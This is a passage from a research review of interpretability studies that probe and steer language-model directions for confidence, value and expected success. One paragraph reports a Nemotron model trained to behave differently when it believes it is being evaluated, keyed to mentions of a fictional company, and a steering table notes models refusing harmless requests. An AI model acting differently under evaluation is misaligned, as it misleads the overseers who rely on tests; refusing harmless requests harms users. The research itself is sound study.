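Llama's best-matching feature correlated at 0.62 with the successor representation, compared with 0.49 for a simple record of which word follows which. Silencing the feature that best matched the corresponding prediction error reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The experiment doesn't show that Llama combines such predictions with rewards, because the tasks with rewards were separate and the researchers trained a different set of autoencoders for each task. An experiment could test this directly by attaching points to some words, then changing the points without changing the sequence.

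Demircan and colleagues stress that Llama developed these signals by learning to predict text, not through reward training. Finding similar signals in a reward-trained model would therefore not show that reward training produced them.

### Estimating beliefs and values separately

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated a model's beliefs and values by different methods. The model, gpt-oss-20b, moved around a 9 × 9 grid in which it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Each prompt showed the whole grid. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions, comparing the model's state before it reasoned with its state just before it gave its move.

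To estimate the model's beliefs, they trained probes to predict its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They combined the probes' outputs into a probability for each of the 142 possible states of the grid.

They could not train a value probe in the same way, because no one knows what value the model places on each state, so there are no labels to learn from. Instead, they inferred the values from the model's moves, using a method called inverse reinforcement learning. It assumes that the model is more likely to make a move if it values the resulting state more:

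probability of a move ∝ exp(value of the state it leads to).

The researchers then found the weighted sum of activations for each state that best predicted the moves under this assumption. The resulting values would explain the behaviour, but the network may not compute them. If a model moved left out of habit, this method would assign high values to the states to its left.

The belief–action gap is the value lost by not making the best move given the estimated beliefs. In the example below, the model has a 70% chance of being in state A and a 30% chance of state B.

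| Move | Value if in A | Value if in B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Left | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

If the model goes left, the gap is 0.4. If it knew the true state, it could go up in A and left in B, for an expected value of 1.7. This is 0.3 more than the best uninformed move, so an agent should be willing to give up as much as 0.3 in expected value to check the state in advance.

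The average results for gpt-oss-20b were as follows. Entropy measures how widely the estimated beliefs are spread over possible states.

| Quantity | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Worth of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Belief entropy | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the model's moves more consistent with its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise. But the first gap rests on a poor estimate of the model's values. In states held out of training, the fitted values predicted only 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, while random guessing among the four directions would get 25%. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so the fall in the gap is partly a comparison between two different sets of values.

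The rise in entropy may reflect the probes rather than the model. After reasoning, the probe found the exact position in 13.1% of unfamiliar states, down from 34.8%. The last few tokens of reasoning may contain less information about the grid once the model has chosen a move. When asked directly about the grid at different points in its reasoning, the model became slightly less uncertain around the time its choice settled, from 0.392 to 0.336 bits, and its accuracy stayed at about 83%.

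Even perfect probes would not have measured expected success, because the beliefs concern the state of the grid. A model's beliefs about its position can be certain while its success in finding a route to the goal remains uncertain. Each move had a fixed result and there was only one goal, so the task did not vary the probability of a move's outcome or the size of the reward. The opposite changes in the gap and in entropy are not a double dissociation, because the researchers calculated the gap partly from the beliefs.

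The study did measure something closer to decision confidence. When the researchers interrupted the model's reasoning and made it answer, the probability of its eventual move averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. They also inserted a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. This always changed its answer when the probability of its eventual move was below 0.7, but only 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95.

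A probe could read how decided the model was from its activations. However, adding a direction for a particular move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than adding a random direction. The intervention was meant to change which move the model chose, not how decided it was, so its failure doesn't show that the model makes no use of how decided it is.

### Gambles with stated odds

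A gamble's odds and prizes should be easy to vary separately, but Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) varied only the odds in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*. They offered Gemma 2 9B pairs of gambles that could pay $0, $50 or $100 with different probabilities. After each choice, they kept the gamble Gemma picked and replaced the other with a random one. Over 3,000 choices, gambles that Gemma favoured were kept more often, which gave the researchers a preference score for every combination of odds.

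They then asked Gemma to rate how appealing each gamble was, and found a weighted sum of its activations that predicted the ratings. Adding the direction defined by those weights to the activations made Gemma choose the riskier option more often in new choices, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 against a certain $3,000. Subtracting it made Gemma choose the safer option more often. A direction based on how much Gemma said it would pay for each gamble had similar effects.

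This experiment did not separate probability from value. When the prizes are fixed, a gamble's odds determine its expected payout. For gambles drawn at random by the researchers' method, the expected payout correlates at 0.87 with the chance of winning anything. Some gambles have equal expected payouts but different odds, such as a certain $50 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. But the researchers looked for one direction that predicted preference, not separate directions for the odds and the expected payout.

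The steering results have the same ambiguity. A model may gamble more because it assigns a higher probability to the better outcome, because it places more value on the largest prize, or because it is less averse to risk. Steering also changed Gemma's risk ratings for activities such as bungee jumping. A lower rating could reflect a lower estimate of either the probability of an accident or its severity.

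*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* has the opposite limitation, because it varies the prize but fixes the odds at 50%. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) varies both the odds and the scale of the payoffs, but it studies choices, not activations. One of its conditions would be useful for a probing study because it shows the model 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option instead of stating the odds. The model has to estimate the probabilities itself, so a probe can't simply recover them from the prompt's text. But the study uses only three basic pairs of gambles, and a probe would need many more to separate odds from payoffs.

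Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, let models choose how much to bet on a slot machine. The machine paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so each bet lost 10% on average. Because the odds and the payout ratio never changed, a larger bet could reflect either a higher estimated chance of winning or a higher value placed on the prize.

The study is better evidence that a probe can predict behaviour without finding a direction that controls it. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, a probe partly predicted what share of its money the model would bet, even after controlling for its balance and the number of rounds played. Adding the probe's direction to the activations did not change the bets. A second direction was the average activation on bold rounds minus the average on cautious rounds. Adding it raised the bets in both models, and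 removing it lowered them.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the direction used to read risk differs from the one that sets the bet. The comparison was not entirely even, because the probe came from layer 22, where an earlier attempt to change the bets had failed. The successful intervention used six earlier layers, chosen for having the largest effect on the bets, and the probe's direction may have a different meaning there.

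Differences between prompts can also make a signal seem to influence risk-taking when it doesn't. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that tracks whether a gain or loss is realised (final) or still only on paper. Across all prompts, bets were 84 Swiss francs larger for each standard deviation increase along this direction. After controlling for differences between prompts, the increase was only 5 francs and no longer statistically significant. Within matched pairs of prompts, changes in the signal and changes in the bet had a correlation of just 0.07. A study that varied odds and prizes would need similar controls, since a probe might otherwise predict choices only because its output and the choices both depend on the wording of the gamble.

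## Steering a language model toward high or low expected success

In their study of the open model Qwen3-8B, discussed earlier, Jiang and colleagues test whether a direction they interpret as expected success affects what the model does. They also compare it with a second direction, which they interpret as how good something is, so their results can be checked for a double dissociation between confidence and value.

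### A direction from a guessing game

Jiang and colleagues began with 300 written conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash or naming a musical instrument. The player has up to five attempts per paragraph and gets +1 or −1 after each. Somewhere between the second and sixth paragraph, the player works out the criterion and from then on meets it on the first try. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's part by following a script, and Qwen only read the conversations.

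The researchers split the first paragraph after the discovery at the point where it met the criterion. In their example, this is where the player adds a dash to a sentence about a sandwich. The value axis is Qwen's average activations after that point minus its average activations before it, averaged across all the games. To score a new text, they calculated the cosine between this axis and the activations at each token, then averaged over the tokens.

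At layers 21 and 22, the score distinguished words after the turning point from words before it with an AUROC above 0.95, even for 25 criteria that the researchers had not used to build the direction. The direction is therefore not specific to dashes or musical instruments. However, in both the new and original games, the words after the turning point come later in the paragraph, so a signal for position could account for some of this accuracy.

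Expected success may also not change much at the turning point, because the player has already named the right criterion and always goes on to meet it. A reader who had followed the game might put the chance of success at 0.95 before the dash and 1 after it. The bigger change is that the player has now done what the game requires. The direction could therefore represent having met a goal, so evidence that it represents expected success has to come from other tasks. The games also can't distinguish value from expected success, since the only rewards are +1 and −1.

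### Confidence, backtracking and code

Jiang and colleagues had Qwen attempt 455 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and then asked it whether its answer was correct. They sampled the reply 100 times per problem and counted Qwen as confident if more than half of them were "yes". The score over the last ten tokens before the reply separated confident from unconfident cases with an AUROC above 0.75. When the researchers wrote the reply themselves, the score was higher on "yes" than on "no". When they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, the score was higher on "no", so the direction does not simply respond to agreement.

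The score was also lower in solutions that backtracked. The researchers generated 4,550 solutions, of which 1,584 contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me recheck". These solutions had lower average scores than the others at the same distance from the start, and the score dropped sharply just before the phrase.

Both results relate the direction to Qwen's assessment of its work. A test on 225 programming problems comes closer to measuring how the direction relates to correctness. The researchers took a correct solution to each problem and made four damaged versions, one each with logical bugs, syntax errors, shuffled lines and one-letter variable names. The correct solution usually scored higher than each damaged version. The differences were largest for shuffled lines (1.05 standard deviations) and one-letter names (0.69).

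But a program with one-letter names still works, so a signal for correctness should drop when the code has a logical bug, not when its names are shortened. This signal dropped more for the one-letter names than for the bug, as would be expected if it tracked how clear or familiar the code looks.

### What steering changes

To steer Qwen, the researchers added the direction at layer 21 to the activations at every token of the prompt and the answer. They gave it 400 unfinished AIME solutions and asked whether each would reach the correct answer. Qwen answered "yes" more often when steered toward high expected success and less often when steered toward low expected success. The effect reversed when they asked whether the answer would be incorrect.

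Steering toward high expected success also made Qwen backtrack less, and steering toward low expected success made it backtrack more. On the programming problems, steering high produced shorter solutions with fewer comments and type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds). Steering low produced long solutions with rambling comments. Jiang and colleagues found similar effects in several later layers.

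Verbal confidence is easy to steer, so a change in it is weak evidence about expected success. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a direction, derived from verbal confidence, that shifts a model's ratings roughly in proportion to steering strength. The models only rated their confidence in this test and solved no problems, so the ratings changed without any change in the solutions.

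*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) reports a different weakness of backtracking. In 84–89% of solutions, the three 32-billion-parameter models studied considered only one answer, but proposed it about five to nine times before stopping. The researchers asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 9 after each proposal, and built a confidence direction from the difference between high and low ratings. They built a commitment direction from the difference between a solution's final proposal and its earlier ones.

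The table shows how far each direction could move the two behaviours, from steering one way to steering the other.

| Model | Direction | Change in probability of backtracking | Change in confidence rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Confidence | 0.59 | 4.7 |
| Olmo 3 | Commitment | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 | Confidence | 0.65 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | Commitment | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | Confidence | 0.74 | 6.1 |
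| DeepSeek R1 Distill | Commitment | 0.81 | 0.6 |

The commitment direction changed backtracking about as much as the confidence direction did, but had much less effect on the ratings. A model can therefore backtrack less without reporting much more confidence. This is only half of a double dissociation, because no direction changed the ratings without also changing backtracking. The confidence direction also had an advantage on the ratings, because Cheng and colleagues built it from activations at the same point in the prompt where they tested its effect on them. The value axis changed both backtracking and the ratings, so it resembles the confidence direction more than the commitment direction.

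Even a direction that changes both might not represent the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Across four models and two sets of questions, ratings on a labelled scale always predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. The probability that a model assigned to its answer usually predicted the two about equally well.

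This difference could arise if the models only applied a cutoff to a noisy estimate of correctness when deciding, because the decision would then share the estimate's noise. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that answer probability predicted. The remainder still predicted the decision but barely predicted correctness. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction specific to verbal confidence also changed the decision.

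Verbal confidence therefore seems to include a willingness to stand by an answer largely regardless of whether it is right. The value axis could represent that willingness. It might depend on what the model stands to gain or lose, but none of these experiments varied the stakes.

### Training models to prefer a word

In the experiment with words such as "grapefruit", Jiang and colleagues used DPO to train 50 copies of Qwen, each to pick one particular word from lists of four or five. The copies picked their preferred word 88% of the time on average, up from 27% before training. The researchers then wrote each option in turn as the model's reply and measured the score at that word. The preferred word had the highest score in 36.2% of trials, up from 21% before training, and this rate rose in 44 of the 50 copies.

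The score at the preferred word also rose in ordinary sentences, by about 25 times as much as at words the copy had not learned to prefer. When the researchers trained other copies to avoid a word, that word had the lowest score in 27.3% of trials, up from 21.9%.

These changes are much smaller than the changes in behaviour. If the copies chose whichever option had the highest score, they would pick the preferred word 36% of the time, rather than the actual 88%. This fits Jiang and colleagues' interpretation that the direction measures the model's confidence after it makes a choice, rather than what causes the choice.

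In a test of 20 of the copies, the models explained less when they used their preferred word in code. Their solutions had fewer lines, comments and type hints, while other words made little difference. One problem was to find when the last ant will fall off a plank. A copy that preferred "vase" solved it without comments when told to use "vase", but added four lines of explanation when told to use "candle". Copies trained to avoid a word wrote more when they had to use it.

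Familiarity could again explain part of this, because DPO makes the preferred word more typical of what the model writes. The same problem affects another experiment in the study, in which the researchers trained Qwen on worked answers from one benchmark, either GSM8K (school maths) or ARC-Challenge (science questions). The score rose on answers to new questions from the same benchmark, but not on answers from a different maths benchmark. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as growing confidence in the area of training, but training also made answers in that style more like the model's own writing.

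Jiang and colleagues found a clearer case of ambiguity between value and expected success in a larger model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B. Other researchers had trained a version of it to behave differently when it believed it was being evaluated, and to treat any mention of a fictional company, Wood Labs, as a sign of evaluation. On a new value axis built for the original model, the trained version scored 0.7 standard deviations higher for prompts that mentioned Wood Labs than for prompts that suggested ordinary use, while the original model showed almost no difference. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the trained version may associate evaluation with reward, or that evaluations may have clearer criteria for success. The experiment doesn't show whether the difference reflects value, as in the first explanation, or expected success, as in the second.

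The researchers also scored 57,432 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. In the quarter of prompts with the highest scores, 33% were requests to extract information from a text, compared with none in the lowest quarter. Politically sensitive questions tended to score low. The same direction showed no such pattern in the base model, the version of Qwen before it was trained to act as an assistant. Jiang and colleagues conclude that later training created the pattern. However, they built the direction from the later model, and it may not mean the same thing in the base model.

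### A second direction for how good something is

A word might score higher because the model prefers it. To test this, Jiang and colleagues used the same guessing games to build what they call the boundary direction, measured at layer 19. They compared the whole paragraph in which the player first meets the criterion, before receiving any +1, with the whole paragraph that comes next, after the first +1.

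Across ten of the DPO-trained copies, the value axis ranked the preferred word highest in 35.9% of trials after training, up from 24.1% before, when the word was in the model's reply. When the word was in the user's prompt, the rate hardly changed, rising from 19.3% to 20.2%. The boundary direction ranked the preferred word highest more often after training in both places.

The researchers then steered Qwen, before DPO, only at the tokens of one option in the user's prompt. Steering toward the positive end of the boundary direction raised the share of trials in which Qwen chose that option from 37.7% to 44.1%. Along the value axis, the share peaked at about 38% with almost no steering and fell with strong steering in either direction.

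Jiang and colleagues conclude that the boundary direction represents how good something is, meaning how likely it is to earn the user's approval, and the value axis represents the model's confidence in its own course of action. An option in the prompt is not yet part of a course of action, which would explain why the value axis had no useful effect there.

The way the researchers built the directions doesn't clearly support these names. Both paragraphs used to build the boundary direction meet the criterion and earn +1, but the player is trying out a guess in the first and knows the guess was right in the second, so expected success should be higher in the second. The boundary direction is therefore at least as good a candidate for expected success as the value axis, which compares two parts of a paragraph whose success was never in much doubt. The boundary direction could also reflect having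 just received a reward, or being further into the conversation.

"Likely to earn approval" describes a probability of success. Because every approval was worth +1, the two directions may represent two kinds of expected success, one for things mentioned in the conversation and the other for the model's own work. The researchers could have made some approvals worth +1 and others +3 to test whether the boundary direction followed the size of the reward.

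### The missing half of the double dissociation

The table shows how far the two directions meet the standard for a double dissociation.

| Steering direction | Verbal confidence and backtracking | Choice of an option in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Value axis, layer 21 | Changed, with steering at every token | Did not rise, with steering only at the option |
| Boundary direction, layer 19 | No result reported | Rose from 37.7% to 44.1% |

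Jiang and colleagues don't report whether steering along the boundary direction changes confidence or backtracking. If it does, the boundary direction may be a more general version of the value axis that also works on the user's prompt, and the two would not be separate signals for confidence and value.

Some evidence suggests that steering would affect both confidence and value. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, identified the main direction along which activations varied while Qwen2.5-14B supported or opposed statements about topics such as abortion. Steering along this direction also changed whether the model classed headlines as positive or negative. It changed choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". For true and false statements about the order of letters, scores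 along this direction correlated at 0.995 with scores along a direction built specifically for truth.

Lu and colleagues conclude that one axis represents both what is good and what is true. When they steered the model toward a false answer, it often produced an argument for that answer, for example by stating that "i" comes before "h" in the alphabet. A direction for agreement would explain many of these results, since supporting a policy and accepting a fact are both ways of agreeing. Whether a statement is true is also a separate question from whether the model will succeed. But the study shows that steering along a direction built from one kind of judgment can change another, so we can't assume that steering along the boundary direction leaves confidence unchanged.

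The top row of the table has a weakness too, because its two results come from steering at different tokens. Steering along a direction can have an effect at one token but not at a neighbouring one, as Kumaran and colleagues found when they steered Gemma's confidence. To show that the value axis affects confidence but not choice, the researchers would need to steer the same tokens in both tests, or show that steering the option's tokens along the value axis changes some other behaviour.

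After DPO, the preferred word scored higher on both directions in the reply, but only on the boundary direction in the prompt. There was no condition in which the value axis changed while the boundary direction stayed the same.

The effect on choice was also small, an average rise of 6.4 percentage points across ten words in one model. Gilg and colleagues, by contrast, had near-total control over Gemma's choices between tasks. The rise suggests that the boundary direction has some influence on choice, but a weak influence is harder to tell apart from the general disruption that steering can cause.

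### Why a direction that reads well may steer badly

Suppose true statements raise activation A by 1 on average and don't affect activation B. Suppose also that both activations contain the same irrelevant variation, perhaps from sentence length, with a standard deviation of 2. A probe that reads A alone would rank a true statement above a false one only 64% of the time. Subtracting B from A cancels the irrelevant variation, so the ranking becomes perfect.

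A alone is a better direction for steering than "A minus B". Adding one unit of A raises A by 1, while adding one unit of "A minus B" raises A by only 0.71 and lowers B by 0.71. The change in B is unrelated to truth, but it may affect whatever else the network uses B for.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether this happens in language models. Let d be the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, and let S be the covariance of the activations among statements of the same kind, which describes the irrelevant variation. They studied the directions

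w = (S + λI)⁻¹ d,

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets how much the direction ignores the irrelevant variation. In the example, w gives A and B weights in the ratio 4 + λ to −4. As λ approaches 0, this becomes "A minus B". At λ = 4 it is twice A minus B, and when λ is very large it is almost A alone, which is the difference in averages.

The researchers tested truthfulness and positive or negative sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for reading was closer to the "A minus B" end, and the best for steering was closer to the difference in averages. The best reading directions had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. When used to steer truthfulness, they changed the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference in averages did. In Gemma, the difference in averages had an AUROC of only 0.60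 for reading truthfulness but still steered it well.

For sentiment, when the researchers probed and steered the model on the same text, a direction close to the best probe steered only 22–54% as strongly as the difference in averages. The best probe direction had at first seemed to steer about as well, but in that comparison the researchers probed the model on long extracts from reviews and steered it on short prompts.

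The value axis and the boundary direction are both differences in averages. Such directions tend to steer well but can be poor for reading. The value axis may have missed a change in how the DPO-trained copies represented the preferred word in the prompt, and a direction designed for reading might have detected that change.

The choice of layer matters more for steering than for reading. The table shows Sadeghi and Becker's results for truthfulness in Qwen3.5, which has 32 layers. The last column shows the change in how strongly the model favours the true answer over the best false one when it is steered with the difference in averages.

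| Layer | AUROC of the best reading direction | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.961 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 0.966 | 0.56 |
| 18 | 0.965 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.961 | 0.12 |
| 24 | 0.955 | 0.10 |

Between layers 16 and 18, the steering effect roughly halved, while readout accuracy hardly changed. Jiang and colleagues' two directions were also two layers apart, so the difference in layer could explain some of the difference in their effects on choice. The effect of depth varies by concept; in Qwen3.5, sentiment became easier to steer in later layers. Ruling out the layer difference as an explanation requires testing both directions at the same layers.

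### Holding side effects fixed

Any large enough change to a model's activations will affect its behaviour, so a direction may seem powerful only because it disrupts the model more. A fair comparison has to hold the amount of disruption fixed. Sadeghi and Becker measured disruption on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering. This divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical. They compared all directions at the same small average divergence, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 depending on the model and concept. If two tokens are equally likely, shifting their probabilities to 53% and 47% gives a divergence of about 0.0018.

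Pushes of the same size relative to the activations can cause different amounts of disruption. A push of 10% of the activations' size disrupted Gemma about 100 times as much as the other two models, so the researchers had to use pushes a tenth as large in Gemma. Jiang and colleagues set steering strength as a percentage of the layer's average activation size, so equal percentages of the value axis and the boundary direction may disrupt Qwen by different amounts. As Sadeghi and Becker point out, equal disruption on neutral sentences doesn't guarantee equal disruption on the task, so the task needs its own control.

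A random direction with the same side effect can serve as that control. Sadeghi and Becker used one when they steered models toward "unknown" on 4,000 factual questions. They sampled six answers to each question and built the "unknown" direction from the difference between questions where none of the six answers was correct and questions where at least one was. This direction is more closely tied to actual success than one built from verbal confidence would be. But the models had declined to answer most of the questions in the first group, so the direction may mainly represent a tendency to decline.

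Wrong answers counted as uncertain if the model seldom repeated them and as confident if it repeated them in at least four of five further samples. The table shows, in percentage points, how many more of these answers became "I don't know" after steering.

| Model | Confident errors | Uncertain errors | Uncertain errors, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | +5 | +44 | +7 |
| Qwen3.5 | +4 | +30 | +9 |
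| Gemma 3 | +2 | +18 | +1 |

The "unknown" direction had a much larger effect on uncertain errors than a random one, so disruption alone can't explain the result. But the random direction also changed some uncertain answers. When a model is close to undecided, steering it in almost any direction can change its choice, so a small change in its choices is weak evidence of what the direction represents.

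Jiang and colleagues don't report steering with random directions, so they can't rule out that disruption from steering hid the value axis's effect on choice. Strong steering in either direction along the axis made Qwen choose the steered option less often, which could happen if steering made the option harder to process. Suppose this disruption lowers the option's share of choices by 5 points in both directions, while the value axis itself adds 4 points in the positive direction and subtracts 4 in the negative. The share would fall by 1 point with positive steering and 9 points with negative steering, and the value axis would seem unable to make Qwen choose the option more often. A random direction that caused the same disruption would lower the share by 5 points, so comparing it with positive steering would reveal the 4-point gain.

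## Language models before and after reward training

Reward training might create signals for confidence and value that a model lacked, merge signals that were separate, or split a signal that combined the two. Researchers can't tell which of these happened by probing or steering only the finished model, so some compare models before and after training.

### A maze of neutral symbols

Language models learn from text that gold is good and mould is bad. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, built a maze out of emoji for office supplies to study what reward does to a model without such associations. A model earned 20 points for reaching a ruler, lost 10 for stepping on a card index, and lost 0.1 for each step onto a receipt. The paper calls these squares Gold, Mold and Path, but the prompts didn't include those names. At each turn, the prompt gave the model's location and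 the symbols on the four neighbouring squares, and the model replied with a compass direction.

Han and colleagues trained their main model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with a variant of GRPO, so it never had to predict its reward. They then computed a Gold direction by averaging the model's activations at the final move of routes that ended on Gold and subtracting the average for other routes. They built a Mold direction in the same way, and control directions from the model as it was before maze training.

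The maze varied the size of the reward, unlike the guessing games used to find the value axis. It hardly varied the probability of a reward, because the model could see the neighbouring squares before it moved. But Gold was also the goal, so a model that reached it both earned more points and succeeded at its task.

### Three averages and one axis

The Gold and Mold directions were nearly opposite, with a cosine of about −0.85, partly because of how the researchers built them. If every route ended on either Gold or Mold, the two directions would be exact opposites, with a cosine of −1. Adding routes that ended on Path prevents this, but the method still biases the cosine toward negative values.

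The average activations for Gold, Mold and Path can be treated as the corners of a triangle. If each direction is calculated by subtracting the other two groups with equal weight, it points from the centre of the triangle toward one corner. When the corners are equally far apart, the cosine between the Gold and Mold directions is −0.5, even though the three corners don't lie on a single axis. The cosine approaches −1 only as Path moves onto the line between Gold and Mold.

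Han and colleagues therefore tried subtracting only the Path average. If the three outcomes were equally far apart, the two directions would then have a cosine of +0.5, but they still pointed in opposite ways. This is better evidence that the model arranged the outcomes roughly along one axis, with Path somewhere in the middle.

In *functional-wellbeing*, Africa reports early results from a replication that uses the original maze and training method. The table gives the average cosine between the Gold and Mold directions in the later layers of each model.

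| Model | Maze training | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 400 steps | −0.54 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100 steps | +0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 375 steps | −0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 400 steps | +0.09 |

The result for Qwen3-4B is weaker than the original and close to what three equally distant averages would produce, so the cosine alone is little evidence of an axis in that run. Llama shows no sign of an axis, but it had not mastered the maze. The most informative comparison is between the two stages of Qwen3-14B, because the same model's cosine went from slightly positive to strongly negative as it learned. Africa suggests that the axis appears in models that master the task. There is only one failure, and it is in a different family of models, so it is too early to know whether mastery explains the difference.

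Even a cosine of −1 would not show whether the axis represents value, because the researchers grouped routes by their final square. A signal that recorded only whether the route ended well or badly would give the same geometry as one that varied with the number of points.

### What the directions do outside the maze

Han and colleagues steered models along the two directions on tasks that had nothing to do with mazes.

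| Behaviour | How they tested it | Toward Gold | Toward Mold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Another language model rated answers to questions about the model's own state and the emoji | More positive | More negative |
| Backtracking | Solutions to school maths problems | Less | More, including long loops of self-doubt |
| Confidence | Probability of "True" when asked whether its answer was correct | Higher | Lower |
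| Refusal | Responses to requests | More compliance | More refusals, even of harmless requests |

The Mold direction also made words about failure and impossibility more likely. Han and colleagues call the line between the two directions a functional welfare axis, meaning the model's own estimate of how far it is meeting its goals. They do not claim that the model experiences anything.

On this definition, the axis is closer to expected success than to value, because a model can do well at a task that is worth very little. However, the researchers built the axis from outcomes that differed in reward, and steering along it changed both sentiment and confidence, so it looks like a blend of value and confidence. It could also be a judgement that things have gone well, which other parts of the network use to produce a cheerful answer or a confidence rating. In that case, separate signals for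 value and confidence could exist later in the network and both respond to the steering.

In *Do bots feel bad?*, Han and colleagues took their activations from the end of a route and didn't report separate readings for the options a model was choosing between. The axis might therefore represent an outcome that the model has reached or is about to reach, rather than a forecast that guides its choice. The effect on backtracking is still compatible with a forecast, since a model could use the axis to compare carrying on with trying something else.

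The axis is also not simply a direction for pleasant and unpleasant emotions. Han and colleagues compared it with the main direction along which representations of 171 emotions differ. Gold fell on the pleasant side and Mold on the unpleasant side, but the cosine between the axis and the emotion direction was only 0.12. The control directions from before maze training did not split this way.

### What was there before the maze

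Han and colleagues got the same effects on sentiment, backtracking, confidence and refusal when they added the Gold and Mold directions to a model that had never trained on the maze. In that model, the axis also distinguished correct from incorrect answers to ordinary questions, but not good from bad outcomes in the maze. Maze training therefore seems to have connected the symbols to an existing direction, a process Han and colleagues call recruiting the axis.

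If one direction already moved both sentiment and confidence before maze training, then maze training can't have merged them. The overlap could still come from earlier reward training, because Qwen3-4B-Instruct's developers had already trained it themselves. Han and colleagues address this by reporting the effects in models trained only to predict text. Such a model might learn the overlap because people who write that things are going well also tend to sound sure of themselves.

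The results also held when the researchers swapped which symbols they rewarded, and across model sizes, model families and reward-training algorithms. They largely held under supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers. A model can learn where to go from examples of good moves, but not that one square earns 20 points and another loses 10. The axis therefore doesn't seem to depend on learning how large the rewards are, which makes it harder to interpret as a signal for value in particular.

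In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin suggests that representations of good and bad in language models come more from learning to portray characters than from reward training. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) cite work by Berg and Kaiser that traces a similar representation through the stages of training. In the OLMo models, the directions for good and bad hardly changed between text prediction, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. But in OLMo-2-32B, the representation had almost no influence on choices at first and became influential during DPO. Training can change how a representation affects choices without changing its direction much, so comparing directions alone would miss this change.

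Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow topic leaves strong traces in a model's activations, even on the first few words of unrelated text. These traces could shift a trained model's score along any direction, which further complicates comparisons between models. Han and colleagues' method partly avoids the problem, because a trace that appears on every route cancels when they subtract one group of routes from another. The concern is greater when researchers score a model along one fixed direction before and after training, as Jiang and colleagues did with models they trained with DPO to prefer a word.

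### Correctness within confidence bins

Han and colleagues tested whether their axis measures only confidence. They sorted answers into bins by the model's confidence, then compared correct and incorrect answers within each bin. They found that the correct answers still scored higher toward Gold, and concluded that the axis tracks more than confidence.

This would follow if the model's expected success were constant within each bin, but the researchers only had a measure of it. Suppose the model's expected success is accurate, at 0.9 for half its answers and 0.5 for the rest. Suppose also that the measure is noisy, so it puts 80% of the 0.9 answers in a high-confidence bin and 20% in a low-confidence one, and does the reverse for the 0.5 answers. The table shows the average reading from an axis that represents only expected success.

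| Bin | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Low confidence | 0.62 | 0.52 |

The axis separates correct from incorrect answers in both bins because each bin mixes 0.9 and 0.5 answers, and 0.9s are more common among the correct ones. With a perfect measure, every answer in the high bin would read 0.9, whether or not it was correct. Narrower bins reduce the differences in measured confidence within a bin, but the answers can still differ in expected success that the measure failed to capture.

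In Han and colleagues' steering tests, confidence was the probability of "True" when the model judged its own answer. This measure is probably noisy, because it may depend on the wording of the question or a general tendency to agree. It may also include a willingness to stand by an answer, which Kumaran found in models' confidence ratings.

The timing of the readings also matters. On the school maths problems, Han and colleagues read the axis immediately after telling the model "That's right" or "That's wrong". A model that had been 90% confident in a wrong answer would already have been told it was wrong. An axis for expected success should therefore separate right answers from wrong ones, however confident the model was before the feedback.

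Binning can show that the axis carries information beyond the measured confidence, but not that this information is about value, because the researchers checked it against correctness. A signal that predicts correct answers better than the model's stated confidence does is, if anything, a better estimate of success.

### Reacting to failure and noticing it

Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reject attempts to measure the welfare of AI systems. As Jhaveri and colleagues summarise the argument, developers shape both a model and the signs they use to judge its welfare, so ordinary training decisions can create or remove the evidence. Nothing outside the chosen measures would reveal a mistake. This objection applies less to confidence than to value, because even if a developer trains a model to state a given level of confidence, researchers can check those statements against how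 often the model is right.

Jhaveri and colleagues, whose team includes Africa, reply that functional welfare is worth attributing to a model only when it helps predict what the model will do. They propose three tests:

- Several independent measures should move together.
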